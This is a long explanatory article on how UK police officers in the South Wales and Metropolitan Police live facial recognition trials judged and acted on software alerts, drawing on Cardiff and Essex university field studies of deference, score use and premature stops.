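# How UK police officers responded to live facial recognition alerts: what field researchers saw and what has changed since

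## The two police trials and the researchers who observed them

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with images of people the police want to find. Two British forces ran long public trials of it in the late 2010s. South Wales Police, whose area includes Cardiff and Swansea, used it at sporting events, concerts and city-centre operations from May 2017 to March 2018. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main force, ran ten test deployments between August 2016 and February 2019.

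When the software finds a resemblance, an officer has to compare the two faces, decide whether they belong to the same person, and send colleagues into the street to check. University researchers stood beside officers in both trials and recorded what they did, which led to three publications. The Cardiff report is *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018), by Davies, Innes and Dawson of Cardiff University. The Essex report is *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), by Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex. Members of the two teams later combined their material in a joint article, *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes.

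### From a passing face to an alert

Before each deployment, the police choose face images for a watchlist and load it into the system. Cameras on a van or a pole stream video to the software, which looks for faces in each frame. It measures the distances between key features of each face, turns them into a mathematical description, and compares that with the descriptions of the faces on the watchlist.

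Each comparison yields a similarity score between 0 and 1. The police set a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert, which shows the camera image and the watchlist image on an officer's screen for the officer to compare. An alert therefore indicates only a possible match. Davies and colleagues thought "automated" described this so poorly that they proposed "assisted" facial recognition instead, the term in the joint article's title.

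The score ranks possible matches by likeness, and how often a match at a given score is correct depends on the watchlist, the crowd and the quality of the pictures. Engineers from NEC, the Japanese company that supplied both forces, told Welsh trainees that the score indicated the probability of two people being the same. If that were literally true, an alert at 0.55 would be more likely right than wrong, but at the first big Welsh deployment, where the threshold was 0.55, officers accepted about 3% of the alerts.

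Raising the threshold produces fewer alerts, including fewer false ones, but more wanted people walk past unnoticed. NEC recommended 0.55, and the Met used that setting at all six deployments the Essex team observed. South Wales Police raised theirs to 0.60 for an Elvis festival in September 2017, got very few matches, lowered it to 0.57 for a boxing match the next month and settled on 0.59 for the Six Nations rugby in early 2018. At one of those rugby matches, a van seems to have stayed on the old setting.

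Other settings determine whether the software examines a face at all. On the first day of the Welsh trial, it could in theory analyse 300 faces a second. The laptops lagged and crashed when the picture filled with people, and by late November the force had cut the limit to 50. A wanted person in a dense crowd could pass the van without the system checking their face, so officers could infer little about who was there from the absence of an alert.

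Officers also could not find out why the software had paired two faces. NEC did not disclose how its algorithm calculated a match, and Davies and colleagues say that neither they nor the police really understood it. An officer had only the two pictures, a score and whatever the watchlist entry recorded about the person.

### What the police meant to happen next

Fussey and Murray set out the intended course of events in London as five steps: alert, adjudication, engagement, identity check, action.

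In adjudication, an officer in the control room compared the two images. The control room was either the facial recognition van or a room close to the cameras. The officer had to decide "on the balance of probability", the standard of proof in civil courts, whether the match was credible. If it was not, the police took no further action and deleted the record within 30 days. If it was, the control room radioed a description of the person to the intervention team, the officers waiting in the street.

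Engagement meant finding and stopping that person. The team then asked them to prove who they were, usually with an ordinary identity document and otherwise with a mobile fingerprint scanner. Action came after this check and meant an arrest if the person was the one on the watchlist.

The Welsh plan followed the same order. Each van usually had two operators, and an intervention team, typically two officers, stood by to stop anyone whose match the operators had confirmed.

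The human step had a legal as well as a practical purpose. Section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 forbids significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing, unless the law authorises them, and since 2013 the government's surveillance camera code had called for human intervention before any facial recognition result affected an individual. How much this protects people depends on how freely the officer judges. Fussey and Murray labelled their diagram of the sequence an indicative process, not a description of formal procedure. It shows what officers heard at briefings and what the set-up implied, and both teams' observations are best understood by comparison with it.

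### South Wales, May 2017 to March 2018

South Wales Police wanted live facial recognition in time for the final of the UEFA Champions League, European club football's main competition, which Cardiff hosted on 3 June 2017. More than 310,000 people were in the city that day. Many were foreign supporters, and British officers would not know the troublemakers among them by sight. That January, the force had won money from the Home Office's Police Transformation Fund on a bid totalling £1.95 million, and it had committed £600,000 of its own. It bought twelve laptops, fitted four vans with two movable cameras each, and added fixed cameras at the airport, the central station and two other sites in the city.

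After the final week the force took the system to a mixed list of events:

- the Elvis festival in the seaside town of Porthcawl, on 22 and 23 September 2017;
- an operation against wanted people in central Cardiff on 18 October, with similar ones there and in Swansea shortly before Christmas;
- Anthony Joshua's boxing match in Cardiff on 28 October;
- four rugby internationals in November and December, and three Six Nations matches in February and March 2018;
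- concerts by Kasabian, Liam Gallagher and the Stereophonics, and a royal visit in January.

Watchlists ranged from nine faces at the royal visit to about 1,260 at the rugby match against Georgia. For the Champions League, the police colour-coded them. Red was for a few people they considered a serious risk to public safety, amber for people with convictions for more serious offences, and green for people whose presence was merely of interest. They used a blue list of police staff to test the system. Each alert showed the colour, so operators saw the person's priority along with their face. Davies and colleagues never learned the exact criteria for putting someone on a list, or how serious an offence had to be.

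The force changed its software halfway through the trial. It used an older NEC algorithm until October 2017, tried a newer one on a single laptop at the boxing match, and had the newer one on every laptop by the November rugby. Officers in the spring of 2018 were therefore responding to alerts from noticeably better software than their colleagues had used at the football.

### London, August 2016 to February 2019

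The Met paid for its own trial. It too tested the technology in public, during live operations, on people who had not volunteered, so Fussey and Murray call the individual events "test deployments" rather than "trials". One of the ten deployments was outside London, at the docks in Hull.

| Date | Place | Watchlist size | Essex team present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2016 | Notting Hill Carnival | 266 | No |
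| 27–28 August 2017 | Notting Hill Carnival | 528 | No |
| 12 November 2017 | Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 42 | No |
| 13–14 June 2018 | Port of Hull, with Humberside Police | 144 | No |
| 28 June 2018 | Stratford (Westfield) | 489 | Yes |
| 26 July 2018 | Stratford (Westfield) | 306 | Yes |
| 17 December 2018 | Soho (Cambridge Circus and Leicester Square) | 2,226 | Yes |
| 18 December 2018 | Soho (Leicester Square) | 2,226 | Yes |
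| 31 January 2019 | Romford town centre | 2,401 | Yes |
| 14 February 2019 | Romford town centre | 1,996 | Yes |

Building a London watchlist was slow manual work. Staff began with the Met's database of arrest warrants, which holds no photographs, then looked up each person in other systems for a custody picture and details of the offence. Sometimes they took a screenshot of the photograph and cropped it by hand. Records went out of date during this process. The criteria also changed. At Stratford, officers cited violence, undefined "other" offences and matters of local interest. From Soho onwards, the criterion was that a person was wanted for violent offences.

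The Met's own evaluation concentrated on how well the technology performed. Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for judging LFR as a police tactic, though the Met had named that as an aim. This left the outside observers to do most of the research on what officers did with alerts.

### How the researchers worked

The Home Office made an independent evaluation a condition of the grant, and South Wales Police commissioned Cardiff University to carry it out. The university's repository entry for the resulting report, by Davies and colleagues, lists the force as the report's funder.

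During the Champions League week, six researchers spent a total of 20 hours and 32 minutes moving between the vans, the fixed sites and the airport, in stints of half an hour to four and a half hours. One researcher later attended LFR deployments on four occasions, for 17 hours in total. Together, these come to about 37 and a half hours of observing LFR, though Fussey and colleagues report 35 hours at seven deployments. Another eight hours of observation covered a separate system, which searches custody photographs for a face from a past crime scene and involves no live camera.

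The researchers took notes by hand, talked to operators about their decisions and sat in on training. They also had the files the system saved of every match, and the logbooks in which operators were supposed to enter each match with their decision and any action taken. A questionnaire after the football drew 31 replies from operators, a response rate of 82%. Operators filled in the logbooks unevenly, above all for the blue list, and Davies and colleagues concede that this limited what they could establish about the system's accuracy.

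The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of academic research, paid for the Essex work through a project on human rights and technology. The work began in June 2018, after the Met had held four deployments, so the team could not examine in detail why the Met had chosen to test LFR on the public. Pete Fussey, a sociologist, did the observing, and Daragh Murray, a lawyer, led the legal analysis.

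Fussey followed six deployments from briefing to debriefing, more than 50 hours of observation. He spent most of that time in the control room with the officers who assessed the alerts, and also talked to intervention teams, plain-clothes officers and planners. The team interviewed regulators and two campaign groups, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, whose staff had been on the street at almost every deployment and had seen many of the stops. These eyewitnesses were also opponents of police use of LFR, which both groups were fighting in the courts.

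According to Fussey and Murray, the Met never refused a request to speak to anyone and did not obstruct access to any site. The researchers showed the force a draft so that it could correct errors, but it chose not to reply. There were so few alerts in London that they could log each outcome on the spot and check it with the Met's evaluation staff, so both sides used the same figures.

The police-funded study is somewhat gentler in tone than the other, but Davies and colleagues report plainly that the system froze in crowds, the mobile app for street officers failed and the paperwork was patchy. The two teams agreed closely enough to write together. Fussey and colleagues treat that agreement as added support, since the studies ran separately and the authors compared results only after collecting most of their data.

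The Cardiff and Essex studies corroborate each other on what officers did, but they were not fully independent. The Cardiff report came out in September 2018, between the Stratford and Soho deployments, and the Essex report cites it as the closest parallel to its own work. Both teams also observed software from the same supplier.

### Two meanings of a correct match

The Welsh and London figures rest on different definitions of a correct match, which affects every comparison between them. In Wales, a "true positive" was a match the operator judged correct. The Cardiff team's summary tables call these matches "confirmed", but the confirmation was the operator's own logbook entry. In London, Fussey and Murray dropped the terms "true positive" and "false positive" and counted a match as correct only if an identity check in the street confirmed it.

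At the first Soho deployment, officers judged three of the five alerts credible, and identity checks confirmed one. That day therefore had three true positives under the Welsh rule but one verified correct match under the Essex rule.

The Welsh definition cannot reveal an officer's mistake because it uses the officers' own judgement as the measure. A match that an operator wrongly accepts counts as a true positive, and a good match that an operator wrongly rejects counts as a false positive. This may be tolerable in a study of how useful the software is to its operators, but it makes the definition close to useless for assessing how well officers judged alerts.

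The Essex definition also has a gap. When officers dismissed an alert or lost the person in a crowd, no one checked the person's identity, so no one knows whether the software was right. The London count of correct matches is therefore a minimum. It is firm evidence about the people officers stopped, but very little evidence about the others the software flagged.

### What this kind of observation can and cannot show

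Its strength is detail that no log would contain. At the Champions League, a flag seller set up a stall in front of a van, and a large Italian flag kept blowing across the camera's view. The operators discussed having him moved on, then noticed that people tended to look up as they approached the stall, which gave the camera a better view of their faces. A log would also miss hesitation, disagreement between two operators or a radio that does not work, all of which matter a good deal to how officers respond to an alert.

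The quantitative evidence is limited. The Met's system produced 46 alerts in the six deployments that Fussey observed, so one or two stops can shift a percentage noticeably. The Welsh numbers are far larger, but most come from a single week of football with the old algorithm. No researcher can have been present for more than a fraction of those decisions, so the Cardiff team had to rely on the logbooks for the rest.

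The officers knew they were being observed. Trainers told the Welsh operators to expect researchers at any time and in any location, and Fussey attended the London briefings. People tend to behave better when they are watched, and for police officers using a controversial new tool that probably meant checking matches more carefully. If so, any haste or deference to the computer was probably more common in ordinary practice than in what the researchers saw. This is a guess, and neither study could measure how observation affected the officers.

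In London, Fussey was also the only social scientist on site. He could not watch the stops while he was in the van, and there was no second observer to offer a different interpretation of what he saw. His conversations with street officers and the campaigners' accounts partly fill that gap.

The most serious limit is that neither study had a comparison group. The researchers did not watch similar officers look for the same wanted people without LFR, or show two groups of officers the same pair of photographs with an alert for only one group. They could describe what officers did after an alert, but they had to infer how far the alert itself changed officers' judgement, which is central to the joint article's argument about suspicion.

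Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. By Romford, the Met had better cameras and a watchlist several times the size of Stratford's, and street officers were, for the first time, making steady use of handheld devices that received the alerts directly. Any of these changes, or more practice, could explain any difference in how officers behaved at Stratford and Romford, and six deployments are too few to separate their effects.

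## How officers in the control room judged an alert

In the Welsh vans, an alert made a noise and the operators turned to the laptop. They compared the two faces, sometimes double-clicking for a wider view of the scene, and decided whether the pictures might show the same person. Then they looked out of the van for that person in the crowd. Often one operator searched the street while the other read out a description from the still image. They had to be quick, because the person was usually walking away.

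### Who sat at the screen

South Wales Police trained 38 police officers and civilian staff as operators for the Champions League final, some of whom did not normally work on operations. Only 23% of those who answered a later questionnaire had any experience of CCTV or surveillance, and such experience did not always help. One officer zoomed the cameras out to show the whole street, as a CCTV operator would, and the software stopped detecting faces.

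Trainees spent about three hours with an NEC engineer. They watched slides, then worked in pairs at laptops, learning to navigate the program, build a watchlist and add their own pictures to it. The engineer also showed them what a match looked like. A larger session on 30 May 2017, the day before the operation began, covered policing, including how stops would work. Davies and colleagues, who had observers at the engineer's session, mention no practice in telling apart two strangers who look alike, which was the skill the job mostly required. After the football, formal training stopped, and new operators got brief instructions from someone who had used the system before.

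On average, the operators agreed that their training was adequate, though 23% did not think it had covered everything they needed. After the event, all of them felt confident or very confident about using the system again. They were confident about working the equipment but had a good deal of doubt about the alerts.

In London the person at the screen was ideally trained or a member of the intelligence team, the specialist officers who watched the camera feeds. Sometimes one officer did this alone, but usually two or more people shared the task. Sharing it did not guarantee a second opinion. Davies and colleagues saw one Welsh operator become the main decision-maker while the others said little, and where police officers and civilian staff worked together, the staff often left the decision to the officers.

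### What they compared

Welsh operators said they looked at the eyes, nose, mouth, jawline and hairline. Officers could reject some matches without comparing features this closely. At Soho on 18 December 2018, the software twice matched a passer-by to a watchlist image of someone of a different sex, and at the second Romford deployment it matched a passer-by to someone of a different ethnicity. Officers rejected all three matches. They also often rejected matches because of age, but this was less reliable because a custody photograph may be years old.

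Officers could easily miss finer differences in the time available. On 17 December an officer at Soho accepted a match almost instantly, while his radio was failing and the person was already well across Leicester Square. A later look at the images showed that the man in the watchlist photograph had moles on his face and the passer-by had none, and that their eyes were different colours. A poor image could also make a correct match look doubtful. At the first Romford deployment the camera image was blurred, but officers accepted the match and an identity check showed that they were right.

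Operators also used information unrelated to the face. Those in Wales told the researchers that it helped to know the offence for which the police wanted the person. Fussey and colleagues point out that this is irrelevant to someone's appearance. Even so, a record of violence can make an officer less willing to let a possible match walk away. At the Champions League, observers noted the operators' concern when they could not find someone from the red list, the colour for people considered dangerous. An officer who accepts a weaker resemblance because the offence is grave is weighing the consequences of a mistake, not just how alike the faces are. Neither team measured how often officers did this.

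### Accepting, then rejecting, in London

Officers in London were meant to accept a match only if it was credible on the balance of probability. This was a modest standard, but an officer who applied it accurately would be right more often than wrong.

At the first two deployments Fussey and Murray observed, both at Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts, some immediately. Identity checks showed that all five were wrong. At Soho on 17 December 2018, officers accepted two more, one of which was correct. Then, at 13:28, the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman on the watchlist, with a score of 0.56. The officers decided they were different people, which was the first time in the three deployments that anyone in the control room had rejected an alert.

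Rejections became more common from then on, though they did not rise steadily. Officers ended up rejecting two of the five alerts that day and six of nine the next. At Romford they rejected two of the eight alerts that the researchers counted on the first visit and six of 15 on the second. The control room had rejected at least nine of those 15, but officers in the street, who by then received alerts on handheld devices, stopped some of the people anyway, and the count of six leaves those cases out.

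Fussey and Murray attribute the change to operators' growing confidence in their own judgement, and suggest that it may reflect a more critical view of the technology. The timing is consistent with this, and by December officers could also learn from Stratford, where every match they had accepted had proved wrong. But the watchlist at Soho was about seven times as long as the last one at Stratford. A longer list gives the software more chances to find a superficial resemblance, so officers at Soho may have seen more pairs that were obviously wrong. The published account does not describe how alike the faces in the Stratford alerts were, so it is impossible to say how much of the early acceptance came from officers trusting the software too readily.

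Decisions made in the control room led to 17 completed stops, and in six of them the software had found the right person. Fussey and Murray conclude from the wider set of stops that human judgement of the matches was "extremely unreliable", and the matches officers acted on were wrong more often than right.

One possible defence of the officers is that they could misjudge an alert without deferring to the computer. The system pairs a stranger with whichever of perhaps 2,000 people on the watchlist they most resemble, so the pairs are inherently hard to judge. Officers may also have accepted any match that seemed worth checking, a lower standard than the official one. A mistaken stop takes up a few minutes of police time, whereas a missed one might leave a violent person at large. Officers inside a van can more easily overlook the effect on the person stopped.

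### When officers disagreed

How officers handled disagreements fits that explanation. In London, Fussey and colleagues report, whenever the officers judging an alert disagreed over whether to intervene, they intervened. Fussey and Murray noted that this had become a policy by the second Romford deployment, where an alert scoring 0.56 divided the officers in the van. They radioed the street team to look for the woman, who disappeared into the crowd, and after further thought they decided the match was wrong.

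This is hard to reconcile with the balance of probability. If one of two officers believes a match and the other does not, the pair have not concluded that it is more likely right than wrong, so under the official standard there should be no stop. The London practice resolved the doubt in favour of the alert. It is one of the clearest examples of what Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene", the tendency to try to stop the person whenever there was doubt or delay.

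Welsh operators did not always resolve their disagreements this way, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Perhaps the more senior or more confident person decided, as the researchers had seen happen in the vans, and was as free to dismiss an alert as to act on it. At the biggest events, Welsh operators also had far more alerts than they could have followed up, so they could not have kept to a rule of acting on every doubtful one.

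### The pull of the score

Every alert carried a similarity score, but trainers told the Welsh operators to disregard it and use their own judgement when deciding whether to intervene. Operators had a practical reason to be wary of the score, because it could rise as a person came closer to the camera and they saw only its first value, from when the person entered the picture.

Operators commonly read scores aloud and remarked on high ones, and the observers thought the scores regularly affected how suspicious an operator was. In London, Fussey and colleagues saw several cases where a high score tipped officers towards stopping someone.

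Davies and colleagues tried to measure how scores affected operators' decisions by comparing the scores with the decisions in the operators' logbooks. For the Champions League they found no clear relationship, because operators had accepted so few matches. More than 1,600 of the 2,632 alerts that week had scored 0.57 or less. At the Joshua boxing match in October 2017, operators seemed to accept high-scoring matches more often, but there was little data. The pattern was clearer at the autumn rugby internationals and again at the Six Nations, by which time the force was using the newer algorithm.

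The scores may have persuaded the operators, or a better algorithm may have given higher scores to faces that were more alike, and operators would have accepted the same matches without looking at the scores. The logbooks don't show which explanation is right, and the study had no comparison group to test them.

The London results suggest that officers had good reason to pay attention to a high score. At Soho and Romford, police completed four stops after alerts that scored 0.63 or more, and all four were of the right person. They completed 13 after alerts at 0.61 or below, and only four of those were correct. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that training operators to ignore the score was a mistake. It would have been better to teach them that a score near 0.7 was strong evidence of a correct match and that a score between 0.55 and 0.60, where most alerts fell, was very weak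 evidence.

An officer who relies on the similarity score may stop looking at the faces. A close double of a wanted person would also score highly, and in that case the human check most needs to be independent of the score.

South Wales Police used the score more openly in its separate system for searching custody photographs. Operators there typically spent about an hour on a request. They compared facial features, scars and tattoos, looked up where a possible match lived and what offences were on record, and sometimes raised the minimum score and ran the search again to see whether the same face came back. They also relied on the score, but they had time to check it against other evidence, whereas an officer in a van had only a few seconds and a radio to work with.

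The threshold also ruled out many possible matches before an operator saw them. Fussey and colleagues observe that raising it shifts part of the decision to the software, because officers never consider the faces that score just below it. So an operator who rejects half the alerts at a threshold of 0.59 may be as sceptical as one who rejects nearly all of them at 0.55.

### What the briefings told London officers

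At every London briefing Fussey attended, the briefers told officers that an alert alone was never enough to confirm they had the right person, and that they had to carry out further checks. The briefers described human involvement as critical.

At some of the same briefings, officers also heard that the system was accurate. On 28 June 2018, the day of the first Stratford deployment, an officer said "it is 100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Another said in July that the technology was very accurate, "despite misinformation".

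The claim of 100% effectiveness is about wanted people the software might miss, and the warning is about innocent people it might pick out, so both can be true. A system could find everyone on its list and still be wrong in most of its alerts. But an officer at the start of a shift is unlikely to draw that distinction, and anyone told that the system never fails will find it harder to overrule. Fussey and Murray thought the mixed messages could undermine the emphasis on human judgement.

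The claim was also untrue, at least on the evidence from Wales, where police used the same generation of algorithm as in London. Three months earlier, at the Wales–Italy rugby match, Davies and colleagues had put photographs of seven volunteers on the watchlist. The volunteers walked past the cameras more than 90 times, in hats, scarves and glasses and at different speeds. The software recognised them on about 76% of the walks, or 81% excluding one unusually poor set of results.

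It is uncertain whether the briefings changed what officers did. On the day officers heard the 100% claim, they accepted all four alerts they judged, and all four were wrong. The overconfidence faded at later briefings, and over the same period officers began to reject matches. This suggests the briefings had some effect, but Fussey and Murray found that the control room operators were more cautious about the technology than the people briefing them. The operators may have learned more from their own experience at Stratford than from the briefings.

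### Why Cardiff rejected and Stratford accepted

Operators at the Champions League final accepted 78 of 2,632 alerts, almost the reverse of the pattern at Stratford. The logbooks have gaps, so not all the others were rejections. Subtracting the figures for the boxing and the Elvis festival from Davies and colleagues' totals for the older algorithm leaves roughly 1,916 recorded rejections and 638 alerts with no clear decision. Operators accepted about 4% of the alerts they definitely judged.

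The most obvious reason is that the alerts were worse. The force used the older algorithm and a low threshold, and it had filled the watchlist with pictures from several countries' police forces, some of them taken from social media or surveillance. People in these pictures smiled, squinted or tilted their heads. Fifteen people on the police's lists of wanted and suspected persons produced more than a quarter of all the matches, and 13 of them had photographs that did not come from a custody suite. An operator would therefore see the same face come up repeatedly beside different strangers, and would need little independent judgement to reject it by the tenth time.

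The system produced an average of more than 650 alerts a day across the city, and the observers described operators as bored and frustrated by the stream of low-scoring false ones. Operators also worked long shifts in a confined space, looking at faces on a screen. The researchers worried that operators would become tired and "face blind", unable to see differences they would have noticed at the start of the day. The equipment also lagged. One observer recorded 90 seconds between the camera image and the alert, by which time the person could be streets away, and an operator called the tool "operationally useless".

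Operators' trust in alerts also depended on how accurate their own earlier alerts had been. During one Welsh deployment, an operator grew visibly frustrated because his van produced no correct alerts, although colleagues elsewhere in Cardiff were finding and arresting people the same day. He became less inclined to believe the alerts he did get. His scepticism was reasonable given what he had seen, but it did not help him judge whether the next alert was correct.

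An officer who expects every alert to be false will nearly always be right at an event like the Champions League, but will also reject the rare true alert. The rejections in Wales therefore cannot all be counted as careful judgement.

The second Stratford deployment in London lasted ten hours and produced one alert. Fussey and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident. After a day of inactivity, the software matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences, and the control room suddenly became active. The officers accepted the match, which was wrong. Fussey and Murray noticed that an alert turned a bored room into a busy one, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that tedium may make officers more willing to accept a match, because a rare alert gives them something to do. This suggestion rests on very few cases. Fussey and Murray recommended that future trials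 measure whether officers accept more matches, and more wrong ones, after long quiet periods.

Boredom alone therefore explains little, since operators in Cardiff were bored with alerts and those in Stratford were bored by the lack of them. Their experience had also taught them to expect different things from the next alert. The London officers had newer software, a cleaner watchlist and very little history of false matches, and their commanders had told them that the system worked. Many intervention officers at Stratford also stood so close to the cameras that a matched person would pass them within seconds, which left the control room hardly any time to hesitate.

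Some Welsh results support the idea that operators were more likely to accept alerts when there were few of them. With the newer algorithm, operators accepted all six alerts at the Liam Gallagher concert, all three at the Swansea operation just before Christmas, and eight of ten at the similar operation in Cardiff. But they rejected all five at the Stereophonics concert. Operators may also have accepted most alerts on some nights because the software was right.

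The gap between the two forces was much smaller once they used the same generation of algorithm. At the Six Nations matches, with the threshold at 0.59, Welsh operators accepted 22 alerts, rejected 22 and left four unrecorded. Officers in London accepted 26 of the 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed. The accuracy of the accepted matches was also similar. The Welsh logbooks record what happened after 12 of the 22 acceptances, and in seven of those the person stopped turned out to be someone else. Welsh operators in spring 2018 therefore rejected a larger share of alerts than London officers did later, but they do not seem to have been much better at choosing which to reject.

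### Deference and scepticism

Fussey and colleagues describe the officers' deference to the software as "largely habitual", but also stress that some officers were sceptical and that their scepticism mattered. The evidence for deference is that officers accepted alerts early on in London, let scores tip their decisions and settled disagreements in the alert's favour. That evidence is strongest for the summer of 2018 and weaker afterwards, since officers who reject six alerts in nine are unlikely to be deferring out of habit.

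In London, officers in the control room sometimes rejected correct matches. On 18 December, an officer in the van judged a match scoring 0.63 not credible because of an apparent difference in age. A colleague had already gone out and stopped the man, who proved to be the wanted person and the only verified match of the day. At Romford in February, street officers pursued a match that the control room had rejected, and the match was correct. On at least two other occasions that afternoon, street officers overrode a rejection and the control room had been right. These cases are not a representative sample, because officers pursued people who they thought looked like the wanted person, but they show that doubting the software did not always make an officer a better judge of faces.

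Planners repeatedly raised the idea of having the Met's "super-recognisers", officers it considered unusually good at identifying faces, judge the alerts. The force had developed the role after the 2011 riots in England, when staff searched large amounts of video for suspects. Opinion inside the force was mixed, and some staff told the researchers that the role was shrinking and had been renamed "identification officer".

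The Forensic Science Regulator, who oversees scientific standards in criminal evidence, had also expressed doubts after a prosecution collapsed over a super-recogniser's flawed evidence. She said the work had no scientifically validated method and no known error rate. She was concerned with evidence in court, and an officer who only decides whether to ask someone's name needs less certainty than a jury. But an unknown error rate was also the central problem with the ordinary operators. The Met deployed some super-recognisers during the trial, but mainly in the street teams, so it never found out whether they would have judged the alerts better than their colleagues in the van.

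## Officers who set off before a decision was reached

The Met's plan was for officers in the control room to compare the two faces and agree that the match was credible before anyone in the street set off. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) reports a deployment at Victoria that followed this order, with the system alerting an officer in the van before other officers approached a man. In the trials, Fussey and Murray often saw the steps overlap or happen out of order. At Soho, an officer left the van to catch someone while a colleague was still comparing the pictures. At other times, officers radioed out a description before they had decided whether the match was credible. At Romford, officers in the street received alerts on handheld devices and acted on them without waiting for the van.

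The researchers call this tendency the "presumption to intervene" but do not formally define it. They apply the phrase first to the early radio messages and later to officers who stopped someone before those in the van had decided. Even so, officers dropped 16 of the 42 alerts without sending anybody.

### One officer leaves while another is still looking

The clearest case is the only verified match at Soho on 18 December 2018, which an officer in the van doubted because of an apparent difference in age. Two officers were monitoring the same screen, they could not enlarge the picture, and the radios were working badly. One of them left quickly to catch the man, and stopped him and checked his identity before those in the van had finished comparing the faces. The police arrested him.

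In the intended sequence, one person judges the match and another makes the stop, so the second has a chance to notice the first one's mistake. Here one officer did both, as had already happened at the first Stratford deployment, where people from the control room made some of the stops. The layout of a deployment encourages this. As Fussey and Murray note in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2023), the control centre is usually in the van that carries the cameras, so the quickest way to catch a matched person is often for someone inside to get out and make the stop.

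Fussey and Murray warn that the arrest does not justify the method. They argue that if officers had behaved this way all day, their trust in the algorithm would probably have been misplaced, because every other match was either incorrect or rejected. Fussey and Murray's table does not quite support this. Of the other eight alerts, officers rejected six and lost two people in the crowd, so nobody checked the identity of any of the eight. The warning is still sound, because one success is little evidence that a method works.

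### Radioing a description to gain time

In other cases the officers in the van stayed there but radioed a description to the intervention team while still deliberating. Two examples, both from Romford, are well documented.

At 11:20 on 31 January 2019, the software matched a woman to someone on the watchlist with a score of 0.57. The team went to look for her but could not find her. Discussion in the van continued, and once she had gone the officers decided that she was probably not that person. The alert at 15:27 on 14 February split opinion in the van, and that woman had also disappeared before the officers decided against the match.

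Fussey and Murray report that every time officers set off before a decision was reached, they tried to engage the person, even when staff in the van eventually rejected the match. Fussey and Murray do not say how many times this happened. The finding depends partly on how they recorded events. They logged a match as credible whenever officers decided to go after the person, whatever staff in the van later concluded, and a team searching a crowd with a description is already attempting to engage someone.

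Neither Romford case is a good test of the presumption, because both women had disappeared before the officers in the van decided against the match. A better test would be a case in which those officers decided against the match while the team could still see the person. If they then called the team off, the early message would have done no harm. If the team stopped the person anyway, the message would in effect have been an order to make the stop.

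### Alerts that went to the van and the street together

Intervention officers had tablets at Stratford and Soho, but the tablets kept failing and officers made little use of them. For Romford, the Met replaced them with smartphone-sized devices, which officers used extensively, especially on 14 February.

The Met intended officers to use the picture in two ways. An officer who had heard only "a woman in a black coat" over the radio could look at her picture instead of relying on the description. The officer could also compare the picture with the person in front of them, as a further check on a match that staff in the van had already accepted. Those staff were still supposed to make the main decision.

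Each alert reached street officers' handheld devices at the same moment as it reached the van, so officers in both places began judging it at once. The handheld devices had no threshold, so street officers also saw a range of possible matches, highest score first, including watchlist entries that had scored too low to cause an alert in the van.

The list gave a street officer more candidates and more chances to find one who looked right. No stop in the published tables began with an entry below 0.55. But the tables leave out matches that officers made independently on the devices, so a stop that began with one of those would not appear.

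Officers could also use the devices to photograph a person and search the watchlist for them without an alert. At the first Romford deployment, an officer did this with two suspected shoplifters in a nearby shopping centre, well away from the van's cameras.

Fussey and Murray write that South Wales Police also used the devices as a second check, but the Cardiff evidence shows that the force only planned to. NEC was supposed to supply an app that would send alerts to intervention teams' phones. The phones had to be on the same secure police Wi-Fi network as the laptop, and the network's security seemed to conflict with the app. Davies and colleagues saw the app deliver alerts late and disconnect without operators or street officers noticing. South Wales Police did not adopt it. Romford is therefore the only place where either team of researchers saw street officers make steady use of alerts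 sent to their own devices.

Officers with the devices at Romford provided an extra check, but they never turned down a stop that the team in the van had asked for. They "frequently" went ahead, in Fussey and Murray's word, when the team had decided against one. This is better evidence of a presumption to intervene than the early radio messages are, because street officers had a real opportunity to refuse. However, the tables show only ten attempts at Romford that started with the van, and in two of those the devices were not working properly or did not receive the alert.

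The number of people stopped depends on whether both officers must agree or either can act alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the officer in the van and the officer on the street each accept 40% of false matches, and that they decide independently. If both must agree before a stop, the police stop 16% of the people the software has wrongly matched (0.4 × 0.4). If either can start a stop, they stop 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The looser rule also catches more wanted people. If each officer accepts 80% of correct matches, the police stop 64% of the correctly matched people when both must agree and 96% when either can act.

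The real gap would be smaller, though in the same direction, because both officers see much the same pictures and would often make the same mistake. The Met introduced the second judgement as a further safeguard against wrong stops, but at Romford a stop could begin on either officer's judgement.

### The five street decisions on 14 February 2019

Fussey and Murray count at least five occasions at the second Romford deployment when an officer with a handheld device made the decisive choice to stop someone.

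| Alert | Time | Score | What the van had done | Result of the identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15:28 | 0.60 | Accounts differ: too busy to respond, or rejected the match | Wrong person |
| 11 | 16:00 | 0.56 | Rejected the match; unclear whether before or after the stop | Right person, arrested |
| 12 | 16:16 | 0.61 and 0.57 | Still deliberating at the time of the stop | Right person, arrested |
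| 14 | 16:31 | 0.56 | Rejected the match after the stop | Wrong person |
| 16 | 17:12 | 0.57 | Rejected the match; unclear whether before or after the stop | Wrong person |

The text and the table do not fully agree about alert 7. According to the text, officers in the van had assessed and rejected all three of the matches that proved wrong. According to the table, they could not deal with alert 7 because they were still occupied with the previous alert, which had arrived a minute earlier and which they disagreed about. Nobody in the van was free to radio the officers on the street, one of whom saw alert 7 on a device and made the stop.

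On the first account, the officer overrode a decision. On the second, the officer acted when overstretched staff in the van had not made one. Both could be true if the staff rejected the match later. Either way, the officer stopped the person although nobody in the van had accepted the match.

The word "overruled", which Fussey and Murray put in quotation marks, also does not fit alert 14. Plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old boy before the team in the van rejected the match, so there was no decision to overrule. The same may be true of alerts 11 and 16. Most of the five stops took place while the team was still deliberating, but the account does not say which. The street officers may have disregarded the team's decisions less often than they failed to wait for them. These faults need different remedies, because telling officers to respect a decision does not help if they act before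 it is made.

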